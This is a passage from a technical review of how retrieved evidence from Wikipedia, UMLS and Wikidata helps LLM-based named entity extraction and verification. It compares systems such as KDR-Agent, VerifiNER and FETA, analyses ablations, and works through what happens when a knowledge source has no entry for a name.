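F1 fell slightly as passages were added, from 65.7 with one to 65.3 with two and 64.8 with three. The collection also suited the test, because the researchers had gathered text from sources similar to those of CrossNER. They used Wikipedia for a second dataset, Few-NERD, where IRRA reached an F1 of 61.4 and the first extractor alone scored 41.3. Precision was almost the same for both, at 68.0 and 68.3, so the whole gain came from higher recall. The second extractor may therefore have contributed more than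 Wikipedia did.

IRRA's query doesn't use the model's reasoning, but it doesn't use the sentence either. Cai and colleagues note that when "Apple" appears in a text about fruit, the search may return a passage about technology and lead the model to choose "company". The model still sees the sentence when it picks a type, but the retrieved passage may already be about the wrong meaning of "Apple".

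### Looking things up before predicting

KDR-Agent reverses the order, fetching background evidence before the model makes any predictions. Mu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Multi-Domain Low-Resource In-Context NER*, divide the work as follows:

1. A planning prompt asks the model which concepts in the text need background knowledge and which names are ambiguous, with a limit of five each.
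2. A program searches Wikipedia for the concepts and keeps only the summary at the top of each article. If it finds no article, it returns nothing.
3. The model explains what each ambiguous name means in the text, without an outside source.
4. The model predicts the entities. Its prompt includes the summaries and explanations, definitions of the types, and five or ten labelled sentences with both correct and deliberately wrong labels.
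5. The model reviews its predictions against a list of common errors, writes a report and revises its answer.

The review involves no new search. According to the paper's formulas, the review prompts include the text, the predictions and the error guidelines, but not the Wikipedia summaries. The last step is therefore self-verification. KDR-Agent is only partly a retrieval-based verifier, since the retrieved evidence can prevent errors in the first answer but isn't used to check it.

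Mu and colleagues tested KDR-Agent on ten datasets, ranging from medical abstracts to tweets and restaurant searches. Its average F1 was 75.4 with GPT-4o, 73.0 with Qwen2.5-72B and 72.9 with DeepSeek-V3. The strongest competing method, Code-IE, which has the model write entities as computer code, averaged 68.1, 66.4 and 64.4 with the same models. KDR-Agent scored higher in 29 of the 30 comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the other, CoNLL2003 with Qwen.

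With GPT-4o, its lead ranged from 0.3 points on CoNLL2003 to 13 on restaurant searches. These leads reflect the whole design, including the type definitions and the wrong labels in the examples, so they are little evidence of how much Wikipedia helps.

The researchers measured the effect of the review by removing it. With GPT-4o, the review raised F1 from 75.9 to 79.4 on NCBI, from 70.2 to 71.9 on OntoNotes and from 57.8 to 60.9 on a set of tweets. They also counted errors as a percentage of predicted entities. Each cell shows the rate without the review, then with it. NCBI has only one entity type, so type errors cannot occur there.

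| Error | NCBI | OntoNotes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span errors | 22.0 → 9.2 | 17.3 → 12.6 | 9.9 → 7.1 |
| Type errors | – | 6.1 → 4.5 | 17.2 → 7.8 |
| Spurious mentions | 16.4 → 5.6 | 24.2 → 17.7 | 24.3 → 12.6 |
| Omissions | 49.6 → 17.8 | 24.9 → 20.6 | 49.0 → 30.4 |

Every rate fell, but by amounts that are hard to reconcile with the F1 scores. If each prediction belongs to exactly one category, the NCBI rates imply that F1 rose from about 53 to 80, but the paper reports a rise from 75.9 to 79.4. The rates for the other two datasets also imply much larger gains than the paper reports. The reported F1 gains of 1.7 to 3.5 points are the more cautious measure of the review's effect. Even these are large for a self-check, perhaps because the review, unlike the yes/no check in GPT-NER, can add and correct entities.

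### Leaving the model to decide when to search

KDR-Agent depends on the model to detect gaps in its own knowledge. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAKE*, found that a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, did this poorly on social media posts that combine text and images. The task includes locating each entity in the picture. The model's outputs usually indicated certainty, yet it was wrong on 63.5% of the samples without a search. When they trained it to search through trial and error alone, it gradually stopped searching.

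They therefore had the model label each training example several times. They marked an entity for a search if the model never got it right, and as known if the model got it right every time. They trained the model on worked solutions based on these marks, then trained it further, penalising unnecessary searches.

The resulting system proposes candidates, searches for the uncertain ones and gives its final answer. It beat the previous best F1 by 3.75 and 2.91 points on two benchmarks, with an average search rate of 68.8%. An earlier system that searched for every entity had a precision of 77.3% on familiar entities, compared with 80.9% for a model trained to answer without searching. This suggests that evidence can make answers worse when the model can already answer correctly without it.

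### Checking names in generated answers

A model can also get a name or number wrong when it answers a question from retrieved passages. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks such answers against the same passages.

Their method picks out the names, numbers and noun phrases in the answer and finds the most relevant stretch of the passages for each. It then calculates a support score:

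support = a × identity + b × meaning + c × consistency.

Identity measures how closely the words match, and meaning is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Consistency is the share of numbers the two texts have in common, with a possible bonus if the evidence contains key terms from the question. The weights a, b and c are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for names, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for numbers. The method subtracts a penalty if it detects a contradiction.

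Because a wrong name can match a passage by accident, the method recalculates the score after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence or stripping punctuation. If the support disappears, it counts as weak. The researchers then use the scores to mark unsupported entities in training data, and train a language model to copy an answer with tags around those entities.

The researchers report AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 50 is no better than chance. Averaged over three datasets, the method scored 84.7 with Qwen2.5-7B, 79.6 with LLaMA2-7B and 87.6 with LLaMA2-13B. These scores are 2.3 to 3.3 points higher than those of the best competing method. Without the small changes to the evidence, the score for LLaMA2-13B fell by 5.5 points.

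Those scores are for whole answers. Scores for individual entities matter more for entity verification, but the researchers measured them only on RAGTruth. AUROC on that dataset was between 77 and 78 for individual entities, compared with 82 to 88 for whole answers. F1 for individual entities was between 67 and 68.

One of the paper's examples shows why Jia and colleagues' tags can't be used directly as corrections. The question is which of two mountains is taller, and the passages give 7,821 metres for Masherbrum and 7,823 for Khunyang Chhish. The answer gives both heights correctly but names Masherbrum as the taller. The trained model tags both "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", although the passages support that height. A program that deleted every tagged entity would therefore delete a correct height along with the wrong name.

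The method also does not check types. The passages in this task serve the same role as the document in entity extraction, so the check is closer to a string search that tolerates some rewording than to a lookup of what each entity is.

### When evidence arrives and what it can change

| System | When the lookup happens | What it returns | What the model may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition augmentation | After the first extraction | UMLS definitions of extracted entities and other concepts in the text | Types; it may also add or remove entities |
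| URA-NER | After extraction and typing | Wikipedia passages matched to the model's reasons | The type and, in principle, the span |
| IRRA | After extraction | One passage that answers "What is [entity]" | The type only |
| KDR-Agent | Before prediction | Up to five Wikipedia summaries | Anything, in a later review without a new search |
| SAKE | Between proposing candidates and the final answer | Text or images for uncertain entities | Any candidate, including its type and place in the image |
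| Evidence-aligned entity verification | Before the answer | Passages already fetched to answer the question | Nothing; it only tags unsupported entities |

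## How much of the improvement comes from the retrieved evidence

A verifier that retrieves evidence also makes extra model calls, gives the model new instructions and often shows it worked examples. Any of these can change the score. To isolate the evidence, researchers have to compare the verifier with a version that does everything else but retrieves nothing. The total gain in F1 then splits into two parts:

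total gain = (check without evidence − no check) + (check with evidence − check without evidence).

The term in the last pair of brackets is the contribution of the evidence. Few studies report all three scores, and the size of this contribution can depend heavily on how the check without evidence is done.

### VerifiNER without its knowledge base

Kim and colleagues tested several reduced versions of VerifiNER on GENIA. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote the evidence about each candidate from memory instead of deriving it from a UMLS entry. The table shows F1 with two extractors.

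| Version | GPT-NER | ConNER |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor alone | 48.26 | 83.92 |
| Plain revision by GPT-3.5 | 49.68 | 73.38 |
| VerifiNER with evidence from memory | 38.40 | 62.87 |
| VerifiNER with UMLS, but no written evidence and no vote | 38.36 | 66.77 |
| VerifiNER with UMLS and written evidence, but no vote | 53.68 | 81.66 |
| Full VerifiNER | 55.46 | 84.97 |

For GPT-NER, the total gain of 7.20 points splits into a loss of 9.86 from the procedure and a gain of 17.06 from the knowledge base. For ConNER, the gain of 1.05 points splits into a loss of 21.05 and a gain of 22.10. VerifiNER clearly needed UMLS, but the gains of 17 and 22 points overstate how much UMLS helps a user, who could leave the predictions unverified. The procedure surrounds each prediction with other candidate spans, which gives the model new ways to make mistakes, and much of the gain from the knowledge base comes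 from preventing those mistakes.

Comparing VerifiNER with plain revision, in which GPT-3.5 rereads the text with the predicted entities marked and rewrites it, gives a different estimate of the evidence's effect. VerifiNER scores 5.78 points higher for GPT-NER and 11.59 higher for ConNER. This comparison isolates the effect less well, because plain revision also lacks VerifiNER's candidate spans and its vote. Plain revision lowered F1 in 10 of 12 tests, which covered three extractors and two datasets, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The largest loss was 19.5 points, for BioBERT on BC5CDR.

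Even the version with evidence from memory may differ from the full system in more than its evidence. The full system's lookup also discards candidates that have no entry in the knowledge base, and Kim and colleagues do not say whether the memory version kept this filter. They had added entities from the annotated datasets to the knowledge base. Some of the 17 points may therefore come from filtering candidates against a list of valid names, including names from those datasets.

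The last two reduced versions consulted UMLS but left out other steps. One skipped both the vote and the step in which GPT-3.5 explains what an entry implies, and it did about as badly as the system did from memory. The other skipped only the vote, and ConNER's F1 after verification was 81.66, lower than without verification. The small net gain for ConNER therefore depended on extra model calls as well as on evidence.

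All of these figures come from a version of GPT-3.5 released in November 2023. A current model would probably write better descriptions of proteins from memory. It might also do less harm when it rereads its answers, since FETA's tagging pass, which uses no evidence, raised average F1 with all four of the 2024 models tested. If a check without evidence already helps, less of the total gain is due to the evidence. The wording of the prompt matters too. DeepSeek-V3 also deleted valid entities when its prompt merely told it to fix any errors.

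### Wikipedia compared with other parts of KDR-Agent

Mu and colleagues removed one part of KDR-Agent at a time, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows how many points F1 fell after each removal.

| Part removed | NCBI (diseases) | OntoNotes (news) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summaries | 3.20 | 0.15 | 1.53 |
| Explanations of ambiguous names | 3.92 | 1.12 | 5.06 |
| Both of these | 5.25 | 1.91 | 5.80 |
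| Final review | 3.50 | 1.68 | 3.06 |
| Deliberately wrong labels in the examples | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.88 |

The version of KDR-Agent without Wikipedia kept the final review, the type definitions and the labelled examples, so the first row separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of reviewing the predictions better than VerifiNER's ablation does. However, KDR-Agent fetches the Wikipedia summaries before it makes any prediction, so the test measures how much they help extraction and gives only indirect evidence of how much they would help a later check.

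On all three datasets, removing Wikipedia lowered performance less than removing either the review or the model's explanations of ambiguous names, which it writes without an outside source. A name such as "Amazon" can refer to a company or a place, and Wikipedia has articles on both, so the surrounding sentence has to show which one the writer meant.

Retrieved evidence helped most with diseases, where a short definition can show whether an unfamiliar term names one. The gain depended on whether the system also used explanations. On NCBI, the disease dataset, Wikipedia added 3.20 points with explanations but only 1.33 without them. On OntoNotes, it added 0.15 points with explanations and 0.79 without them. Mu and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs, so differences this small may be noise.

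Without Wikipedia or the explanations, KDR-Agent still scored 2 to 4 points above Code-IE, its strongest competitor, on these datasets. The full system led by 6 to 9 points, so a fair part of that lead came from the type definitions, the examples and the review.

### FETA's lead over VerifiNER

Shlyk and colleagues report that FETA, which uses no knowledge base, outperforms VerifiNER. On BC5CDR, F1 was 79.2 for FETA and 61.9 for VerifiNER. On GENIA, it was 58.0 for FETA and 55.5 for VerifiNER. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that a well-designed second pass can replace retrieval.

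The VerifiNER figures match the published ones for GPT-3.5 with GPT-NER as the extractor, whose low recall explains most of the gap on BC5CDR. Recall after verification was 46.9, so even perfect precision would give an F1 of only

2 × 1 × 0.469 / (1 + 0.469) = 0.639.

VerifiNER was therefore within about two points of the highest score it could reach at that recall.

VerifiNER had much higher precision than FETA, at 91.0 against 76.8 on BC5CDR and 72.4 against 57.2 on GENIA. The retrieved evidence doesn't account for all of this advantage. On BC5CDR, GPT-NER's precision was already 79.8 before verification, higher than FETA's final figure. On GENIA, GPT-NER's precision started at 56.4, close to FETA's final figure, and VerifiNER raised it by 16 points.

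The tests also used different texts. Kim and colleagues sampled 100 abstracts from BC5CDR, while Shlyk and colleagues list 500 in their test set. Shlyk and colleagues do not say which language model produced FETA's scores in this comparison, but all the models they tested are newer than GPT-3.5.

Comparing each verifier with its own starting point is more informative. On BC5CDR, VerifiNER raised F1 by 2.4 to 5.4 points, depending on the extractor. FETA's tagging pass alone raised it by 0.8 to 5.4 points, depending on the model, but that test covered only diseases. VerifiNER's range falls within FETA's, so the published results do not show that either approach is better at checking predictions. To find out, researchers would have to run both verifiers on the same predictions with the same language model.

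### Whether stronger models gain less

Wang and colleagues found that URA-NER's Wikipedia check helped DeepSeek-R1 less than it helped the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how many points of F1 the check added.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | DeepSeek-R1, one example |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 4.53 | 3.79 |
| Politics | 4.98 | 2.44 |
| Music | 5.07 | 1.09 |
| Literature | 4.27 | 2.82 |
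| AI | 6.95 | 3.49 |
| CoNLL2003 | 3.13 | 1.08 |

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 on science may be 3.13, because the score and gain printed in the paper do not agree. Either way, the check helped the larger model less on every dataset.

DeepSeek-R1 also started from higher scores, which left less to improve, but that explains only part of the difference. Averaged over the five CrossNER fields, the check closed about 19% of the gap to a perfect score for Qwen and 11% for DeepSeek. Even this comparison is uncertain because the models were given different numbers of examples. Evidence might matter more with only one example, since the model has less other information to use. But Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen's spans were much worse with one example, and evidence about types can do little to correct a badly chosen span.

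A stronger model may benefit less from any help. URA-NER's two-stage method of choosing labelled examples added about 3.5 points on average for Qwen but about one for DeepSeek, a steeper drop than for the Wikipedia check. FETA's tagging pass, which uses no evidence, also added less with Llama 3.3 than with the weaker GPT-4o mini. The Wikipedia check's smaller gain for DeepSeek therefore cannot be confidently attributed to DeepSeek's knowledge.

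In *LLMs in Biomedical*, Monajatipoor, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that retrieved definitions improved entity extraction on two datasets and worsened it on a third. They had a model list words in a text that might be medical entities, looked them up in UMLS and gave the model the definitions before it extracted entities. The prompt contained no labelled examples. On I2B2, a set of clinical notes, the definitions raised F1 by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.8 for GPT-4. On NCBI, the gains were 6.5 and 5.3. On BC2GM, a set of texts with labelled genes, F1 fell by about 8 points for GPT-3.5 and by 1 for GPT-4.

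Munnangi and colleagues attribute the losses on genes to UMLS, which covers medicine better than genetics. GPT-4 seems to have been less affected by unhelpful definitions. Similarly, putting all the definitions in a single prompt helped GPT-4 but not GPT-3.5. The study is also one of the better tests of the effect of evidence because it included irrelevant definitions as a control.

A model's knowledge of a language can matter as much as its general ability. *Enhancing Hindi NER in Low Context* (Singh, Mishra and Tiwary, 2025) compared models' F1 scores on Hindi text with and without passages from Hindi Wikipedia.

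| Model | Without Wikipedia | With Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, trained on the task | 49.55 | 71.50 |
| MuRIL, trained on the task | 69.08 | 70.40 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the task | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompted | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 20 | 33 |

XLM-R is an encoder for about 100 languages, and MuRIL is an encoder for Indian languages. Text from Wikipedia raised XLM-R's score to MuRIL's level but gave MuRIL little information that it lacked. MuRIL's score fell to 64.01 when the program used the whole sentence as its search query. It rose above its original level only when the program also searched for the names that MuRIL had predicted without Wikipedia.

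XLM-R's score rose to 64.64 when the sentence was used as the search query, and to 71.51 after a second round that searched for the names the model had predicted. The first round accounted for about 15 of the 22 points gained. The encoders had been trained on text with Wikipedia passages attached, so these gains don't measure the effect of adding evidence to an already trained model.

The test also favoured retrieval, since about 59% of its sentences have only two to five words. The encoders gained most on short sentences, which give little context for working out what a name refers to.

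The results for prompted models are harder to interpret. Llama 3 did better than GPT-3.5 without Wikipedia and worse with it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Llama models' lower limits on input length may explain this. They also tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 sentences and Llama 3 on 20,000. Their introduction gives GPT-3.5's scores as 17 and 31.

These studies do not show a steady decline in the value of evidence as models improve. A weak model may fail to use the retrieved passage even when it lacks the information, and a strong model may not need the passage. The largest gains should therefore come from models of intermediate ability, or from capable models when the passage supplies information they lack.

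### Familiar benchmarks and rare entities

The benchmarks may understate the value of evidence. GENIA and CoNLL2003 date from 2003, NCBI from 2014 and BC5CDR from 2016, so current models have probably been trained on text about most of their entities. WNUT17 tested new and emerging entities in 2017, but few of those are new to a model now. A small gain on these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence would help with a recent entity, such as a drug named last month.

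If strong models need less evidence in general, the gain from retrieved evidence should be small even for rare entities, but if the benchmarks are too familiar, the gain should grow as entities become rarer. Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Link* by varying model size, reasoning and retrieval separately. In their entity-linking task, the model received a picture and a text in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese with a marked name, and had to give the title of the matching English Wikipedia article.

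The experiments used three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of open models. Each size comes in a standard version and a version trained to reason at length before answering. With retrieval, the model had to search Wikipedia at least once and could search up to 20 times. The table shows average accuracy, with embedding-based search.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, standard | 63.5 | 54.3 |
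| 2B, reasoning | 62.7 | 59.1 |
| 4B, standard | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| 4B, reasoning | 79.6 | 83.7 |
| 8B, standard | 83.5 | 82.9 |
| 8B, reasoning | 84.2 | 87.9 |

Searching made the two smallest models worse, and it helped the larger models only when they could also reason about what they found. Over this range, more capable models made better use of evidence.

Pengpun and colleagues then looked at rare entities, those in the lowest 5% on measures such as page views, number of language editions or number of facts in Wikidata. For the 8B reasoning model, searching added 3.8 points overall and 18.8 on sparsely documented entities. Reasoning without search brought no significant improvement on rare entities, so extra reasoning alone can't explain the gain. Most tests of entity verifiers don't separate the effect of retrieval from that of extra reasoning.

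The sets of entities classed as rare by different measures shared only 37% of their members on average. For example, India's 2016 withdrawal of banknotes has a detailed article but few links to other entries. Cultural Pangea, the best earlier model, lost 37.0 points of accuracy on entities with few Wikidata facts and 37.7 points on those with few page views. A test based only on popularity would miss many of the entities that a model needs help with.

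This is good evidence that familiar benchmarks understate the value of retrieval, but it comes from a task that suits retrieval unusually well. The mention is already marked, so span errors cannot occur. Every correct answer is a Wikipedia title, and the search returns Wikipedia titles. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model seeing the title's exact wording, much as a lookup supplies the exact code in the phenotype tests. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

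Rare entities are also harder to search for. Pengpun and colleagues trace 72% of their system's remaining errors to failed retrieval. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites tests with simple questions about entities, in which embedding search did much worse than keyword search and worked mainly for common entities that had appeared in its training data. Embedding search did better than keyword search in the multilingual test, probably because a name in Tamil or Japanese script shares no letters with an English title. Evidence may therefore be hardest to find for the entities where a model needs it most, and a better language model would not solve that problem.

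Recent extraction tests cover only part of this question. *Auto-Features* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with an encoder at finding the names of car features. Both did worse on features that were rarer in their training data, but the language model's lead in F1 grew from 1.6 points on frequent features to 5.5 on features that neither had seen in training. The researchers attribute the wider lead partly to the language model's broader knowledge. This suggests that background knowledge matters most for unfamiliar names. However, the test involved no retrieval, and the language model may know a feature well even if it is missing from the training labels.

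*From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) tests retrieval with recent models on reports about cyberattacks. The program retrieved other passages from the same report, and the researchers excluded outside knowledge. Any gain therefore comes from reading more of the document, and the study doesn't measure what an encyclopedia or database would add. Retrieving more passages made little difference overall. With GLM-5.3-Flash, F1 for hacker groups fell from 0.719 to 0.683 as the number of passages rose, while F1 for another category rose from 0.344 to 0.389.

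Entity familiarity seems to be a better predictor of where evidence helps than model strength. GPT-5.1 still gained 19 points from a search tool when it had to supply phenotype codes, which are hard to memorise, while SAKE's designers found that searching every time could lower precision on well-known entities. Gains may also shrink on standard benchmarks because, as models learn more facts, a larger share of their remaining errors probably concerns the annotators' conventions, which an encyclopedia article does not settle. Nobody has yet tested these explanations together by running a current model on new entities with the same verifier, with and without evidence.

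### Why medical question answering is a poor guide

Retrieval has been studied for longer in medical question answering, with mixed results. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies. In one, retrieval eliminated made-up answers to questions about contrast agents for medical scans. In another, it reduced made-up answers about public health by more than 40%. In a third, on antibiotics to prevent heart infections, it left one model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered that of two others.

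Even the good results do not carry over directly to entity extraction. A retrieved passage can contain the answer to a medical question, but an entry that defines lymphocytes does not show whether an annotator would include the word "human" in the span.

The study's own experiment is more useful here as a warning that near-copies of test cases can inflate retrieval scores. Yuan and colleagues asked models to infer where in the brain a seizure began from a description of it, and gave them similar labelled cases. They also tested a simple program that used the most similar cases without any language model, which reached an F1 of 55.72, weighted by how common each brain region was. The score fell to 50.43 when they prevented identical descriptions from appearing in both the test and reference sets, and to 48.97 when they did the same for cases from the same publication, so up to about seven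 points had come from finding near-copies of the test cases.

An entity verifier can benefit from the same kind of overlap if its knowledge base contains phrases from an annotated dataset. Kim and colleagues could measure this benefit by rerunning VerifiNER with only UMLS entries and comparing the result with the version that generates its evidence instead of retrieving it.

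## When the source has no entry or a misleading one

Kim and colleagues added annotated phrases to UMLS before testing VerifiNER, so their knowledge base covered more than 90% of the true entities. With an ordinary source, a verifier will find no entry for far more of the names it looks up, and it needs a rule for handling them. A bad rule can cause more errors than the retrieved evidence can correct.

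### Supported, contradicted and nothing found

A lookup can have three outcomes. If the extractor labels "PU.1" as a protein and the entry describes a protein, the outcome is "supported". If it labels "retinoic acid" as a protein and the entry describes a small molecule, the outcome is "contradicted". If the source has no entry for the name, or the entry doesn't make the type clear, the outcome is "nothing found".

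A missing entry contradicts a prediction only if the source is complete. HPO is complete for its own codes, so a code missing from the current release does not exist. Wikipedia is not a complete list of people or companies, and its editors reject articles on subjects with too little published coverage, so a missing article is weak evidence against a prediction.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026) report the three outcomes separately in *LLMPEDIA*. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, taking each new subject from a link in an earlier article. They then split a sample of the articles into single claims, and a smaller model compared each claim with retrieved text. The search used only the subject's name, so the article could not influence which evidence it returned. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, contradicted 1.2% and was insufficient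 for 30.5%.

The insufficient share grew as the articles were further from the starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Links from the starting article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | Evidence insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 84 | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 51 | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |

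A program that counted insufficient evidence as a contradiction would report an error rate of 6% one link away and 44% six links away, even though a smaller share of claims was contradicted at six links. Some of the claims with insufficient evidence are probably false, since models also make more things up about obscure subjects, but there is no way to tell how many from the evidence.

A failed lookup also differs from a missing entry. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether AI agents have completed computer tasks. The system separately records whether a check refuted the agent's work, couldn't be done with the available material, or crashed or timed out. Only conclusive evidence counts as a refutation. An entity verifier could use the same distinctions. If Wikidata's server doesn't respond, the verifier should try again instead of recording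 that the entity has no entry.

Language models do not reliably distinguish these outcomes on their own. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge news summaries, some of which added information that was not in the article. The models had to tell true additions from false ones. One summary, for example, correctly called Scotland a "home nation of the United Kingdom", although the article did not. The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4o's errors, and in 30% of them the model had classed a true addition as false for lack of evidence.

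Qi and colleagues also tried removing the option of an open verdict. Llama 3 8B had to keep searching until it could answer either "support" or "contradict", and the researchers noticed that it began to overcorrect. F1 fell from 0.464 to 0.443. (The paper prints 0.416 for the lower score, but the precision and recall beside it give 0.443 when combined in the same way as for the higher one.)

### What it costs to drop unfound names

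Suppose a collection of texts contains 100 true entities and an extractor makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. Precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. The source has entries for 4 of the 20 wrong predictions. A simple verifier drops every prediction without an entry and keeps the rest.

If the source covers 90% of the true entities, the verifier keeps 72 right predictions and 4 wrong ones, and F1 rises to 81.8. If the source covers 36%, the verifier keeps only about 29 right predictions, and F1 falls to 43.4. For a coverage of c, written as a fraction, and assuming that the extractor's right predictions are as well covered as other true entities,

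F1 = 2 × 80c / (80c + 4 + 100).

This equals the original 0.80 when c is about 0.87. Below 87% coverage, the extractor does better without the verifier.

Deleting predictions lowers F1 if the share of deleted predictions that were correct is more than half of F1, which here is 40%. At 90% coverage, the verifier deletes 24 predictions, of which 8 (33%) were correct, so F1 rises. At 36% coverage, it deletes about 67, of which 51 (76%) were correct, so F1 falls.

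A missing entry is also weaker evidence of an error when the source's coverage is lower. At 90% coverage, a prediction without an entry has a 67% chance of being wrong. At 36% coverage, the chance is 24%, barely above the 20% for any prediction before the lookup.

The break-even point also depends on how many wrong predictions have entries. Assuming only four is generous, because mistyped entities and spurious mentions such as "retinoic acid" are usually real things that a good source describes. If 10 of the 20 wrong predictions had entries, the source would need to cover 92% of the true entities. The break-even point is lower for a weak extractor. If only 50 of its 100 predictions are right, and a fifth of the wrong ones again have entries, dropping unfound names helps above 73% coverage. This may partly explain why VerifiNER, which discards candidates without an entry, helped weak extractors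 most.

### How much real sources cover

Several research groups have measured how often a lookup succeeds, usually as part of other work. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write short texts in 13 languages about everyday subjects, such as a person having dinner. GPT-4o-mini extracted the foods, books, songs and similar items, and a program looked them up in Wikidata.

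*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge base of 6.1 million entities, built by starting from a single entity and repeatedly asking GPT-4.1 for facts about it and about each new entity that came up. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) repeats the process with GPT-5.1 and a better method for separating entities that share a name. The result, GPTKB 2.0, has 1.6 million entities.

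| Study | Names looked up | Source | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Entities in the summaries of FHSumBench | Wikidata | 35.9 |
| Qi and colleagues | Entities in the summaries of FHSumBench | Wikipedia | 55.2 |
| Qi and colleagues | Entities in the summaries of M-XSum | Wikipedia | 45 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Items in model-written texts, by topic | Wikidata | 64 to 74 |
| Saeed and Razniewski | Subjects of GPT-5-mini's articles | Wikipedia | 56.7 |
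| Hu and colleagues, GPTKB v1.5 | Entities listed by GPT-4.1 | Wikidata | 43 |
| Hu and colleagues, GPTKB 2.0 | Entities listed by GPT-5.1 | Wikidata | 63.2 |

All of these figures are well below the example's break-even point of 87%. They do not measure coverage exactly, because some of the names belong to nothing real, and a good source should have no entry for those. Search failures also lower the figures. The 35.9% for FHSumBench seems low, because Qi and colleagues built the dataset partly by attaching Wikidata descriptions to names in 501 of its 1,336 summaries. The search probably missed some existing entries.

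A verifier has no entry to check against if the source lacks one or if the search misses it. A better search, for instance with more aliases, can find a missed entry, but if the source has none, the verifier needs another source.

None of these studies looked up gene or drug names in a medical database, where coverage may well be higher.

### Whether a missing entry points to an invention

Zhao and colleagues found no Wikidata match for 26% of the items about transport and 36% of those about clothing, with the other topics in between. They reviewed the unmatched items by hand and found that the models had often made up books, songs and dishes, but they give no count. Other unmatched items were probably extraction errors. In a hand check of four languages, 10% to 14% of the items that GPT-4o-mini extracted were wrong, such as utensils labelled as food. The Wikidata search can filter out such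 errors, which would then count as unmatched.

Wikidata also lacked many of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 (36.8% of a sample of 1,000), but few of the missing ones were invented. Hu and colleagues searched the web for them and confirmed that 90.5% were real. They found no evidence for 4.6%, and the remaining 4.9% were plausible but unconfirmed.

The earlier GPTKB v1.5 supports the same conclusion. Wikidata lacked 57% of the entities in this version, but only 11.3% of all the version's entities lacked support in a web search. So at most about a fifth of the entities missing from Wikidata also lacked web support.

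The difference between the projects probably comes from the writing task and the models. A model writing a short text about someone reading a book can make up a title, and Zhao and colleagues included several models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues asked much stronger models for facts.

Entity extraction should resemble GPTKB more than MAKIEval in this respect, provided that the document itself is reliable. Once a string search has removed the invented mentions, any remaining name without an encyclopedia article does appear in the document. The missing article is only weak evidence about whether the name refers to an entity of a wanted type.

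### Which entities the sources miss

Obscure entities are missing most often, as the falling Wikipedia coverage in LLMPEDIA shows. In GPTKB 2.0, 62.5% of the entities missing from Wikidata appeared only once in the knowledge base, compared with 55.6% of all its entities. The difference is modest, and Wikidata also lacks entities that appear repeatedly.

Many real things are parts of larger ones and may never get entries of their own. GPTKB 2.0 contains 309 entities named "Faculty of Law", each at a different university, and 113 named "Terminal 1". News reports also mention private individuals, local businesses and minor officials that may never get entries.

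None of these studies reports coverage by language. The gaps are probably larger outside English, because the English Wikipedia has far more articles than the Hindi or Tamil editions. Zhao and colleagues searched for each name in the language of the text and then in English, which helps with internationally known entities but not with a singer known only from Tamil newspapers. They had planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, where coverage is likely to be worst, but left them out because open models wrote those languages too poorly.

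The studies do not break coverage down by period either. A copy of a database cannot contain drugs named since it was made. Historical documents mention shopkeepers, clerks and villages that no encyclopedia editor has written about, sometimes under names that have since changed.

Sources are more likely to lack entries for people and places that have little written about them, so a verifier that drops names it cannot find removes these disproportionately. An average F1 score can hide this if the test texts mostly mention well-known entities.

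### What to do with unfound names

To compare policies, suppose that in the example with 100 true entities, the verifier also reads the entries it finds and correctly removes the four wrong predictions that have entries.

| Policy for unfound names | F1 at 90% coverage | F1 at 36% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 83.7 | 44.7 |
| Keep them | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| Send them to a person who judges them correctly | 88.9 | 88.9 |

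Compared with dropping names the verifier cannot find, keeping them lowers the score by about two points when coverage is high and raises it by 37 when coverage is low. Keeping them is therefore the safer default when nobody has measured coverage for the texts. The verifier can mark these names as unchecked so that later users do not take them as confirmed. Dropping them makes sense if coverage is very high, or if a false entry is much more harmful than a missing one.

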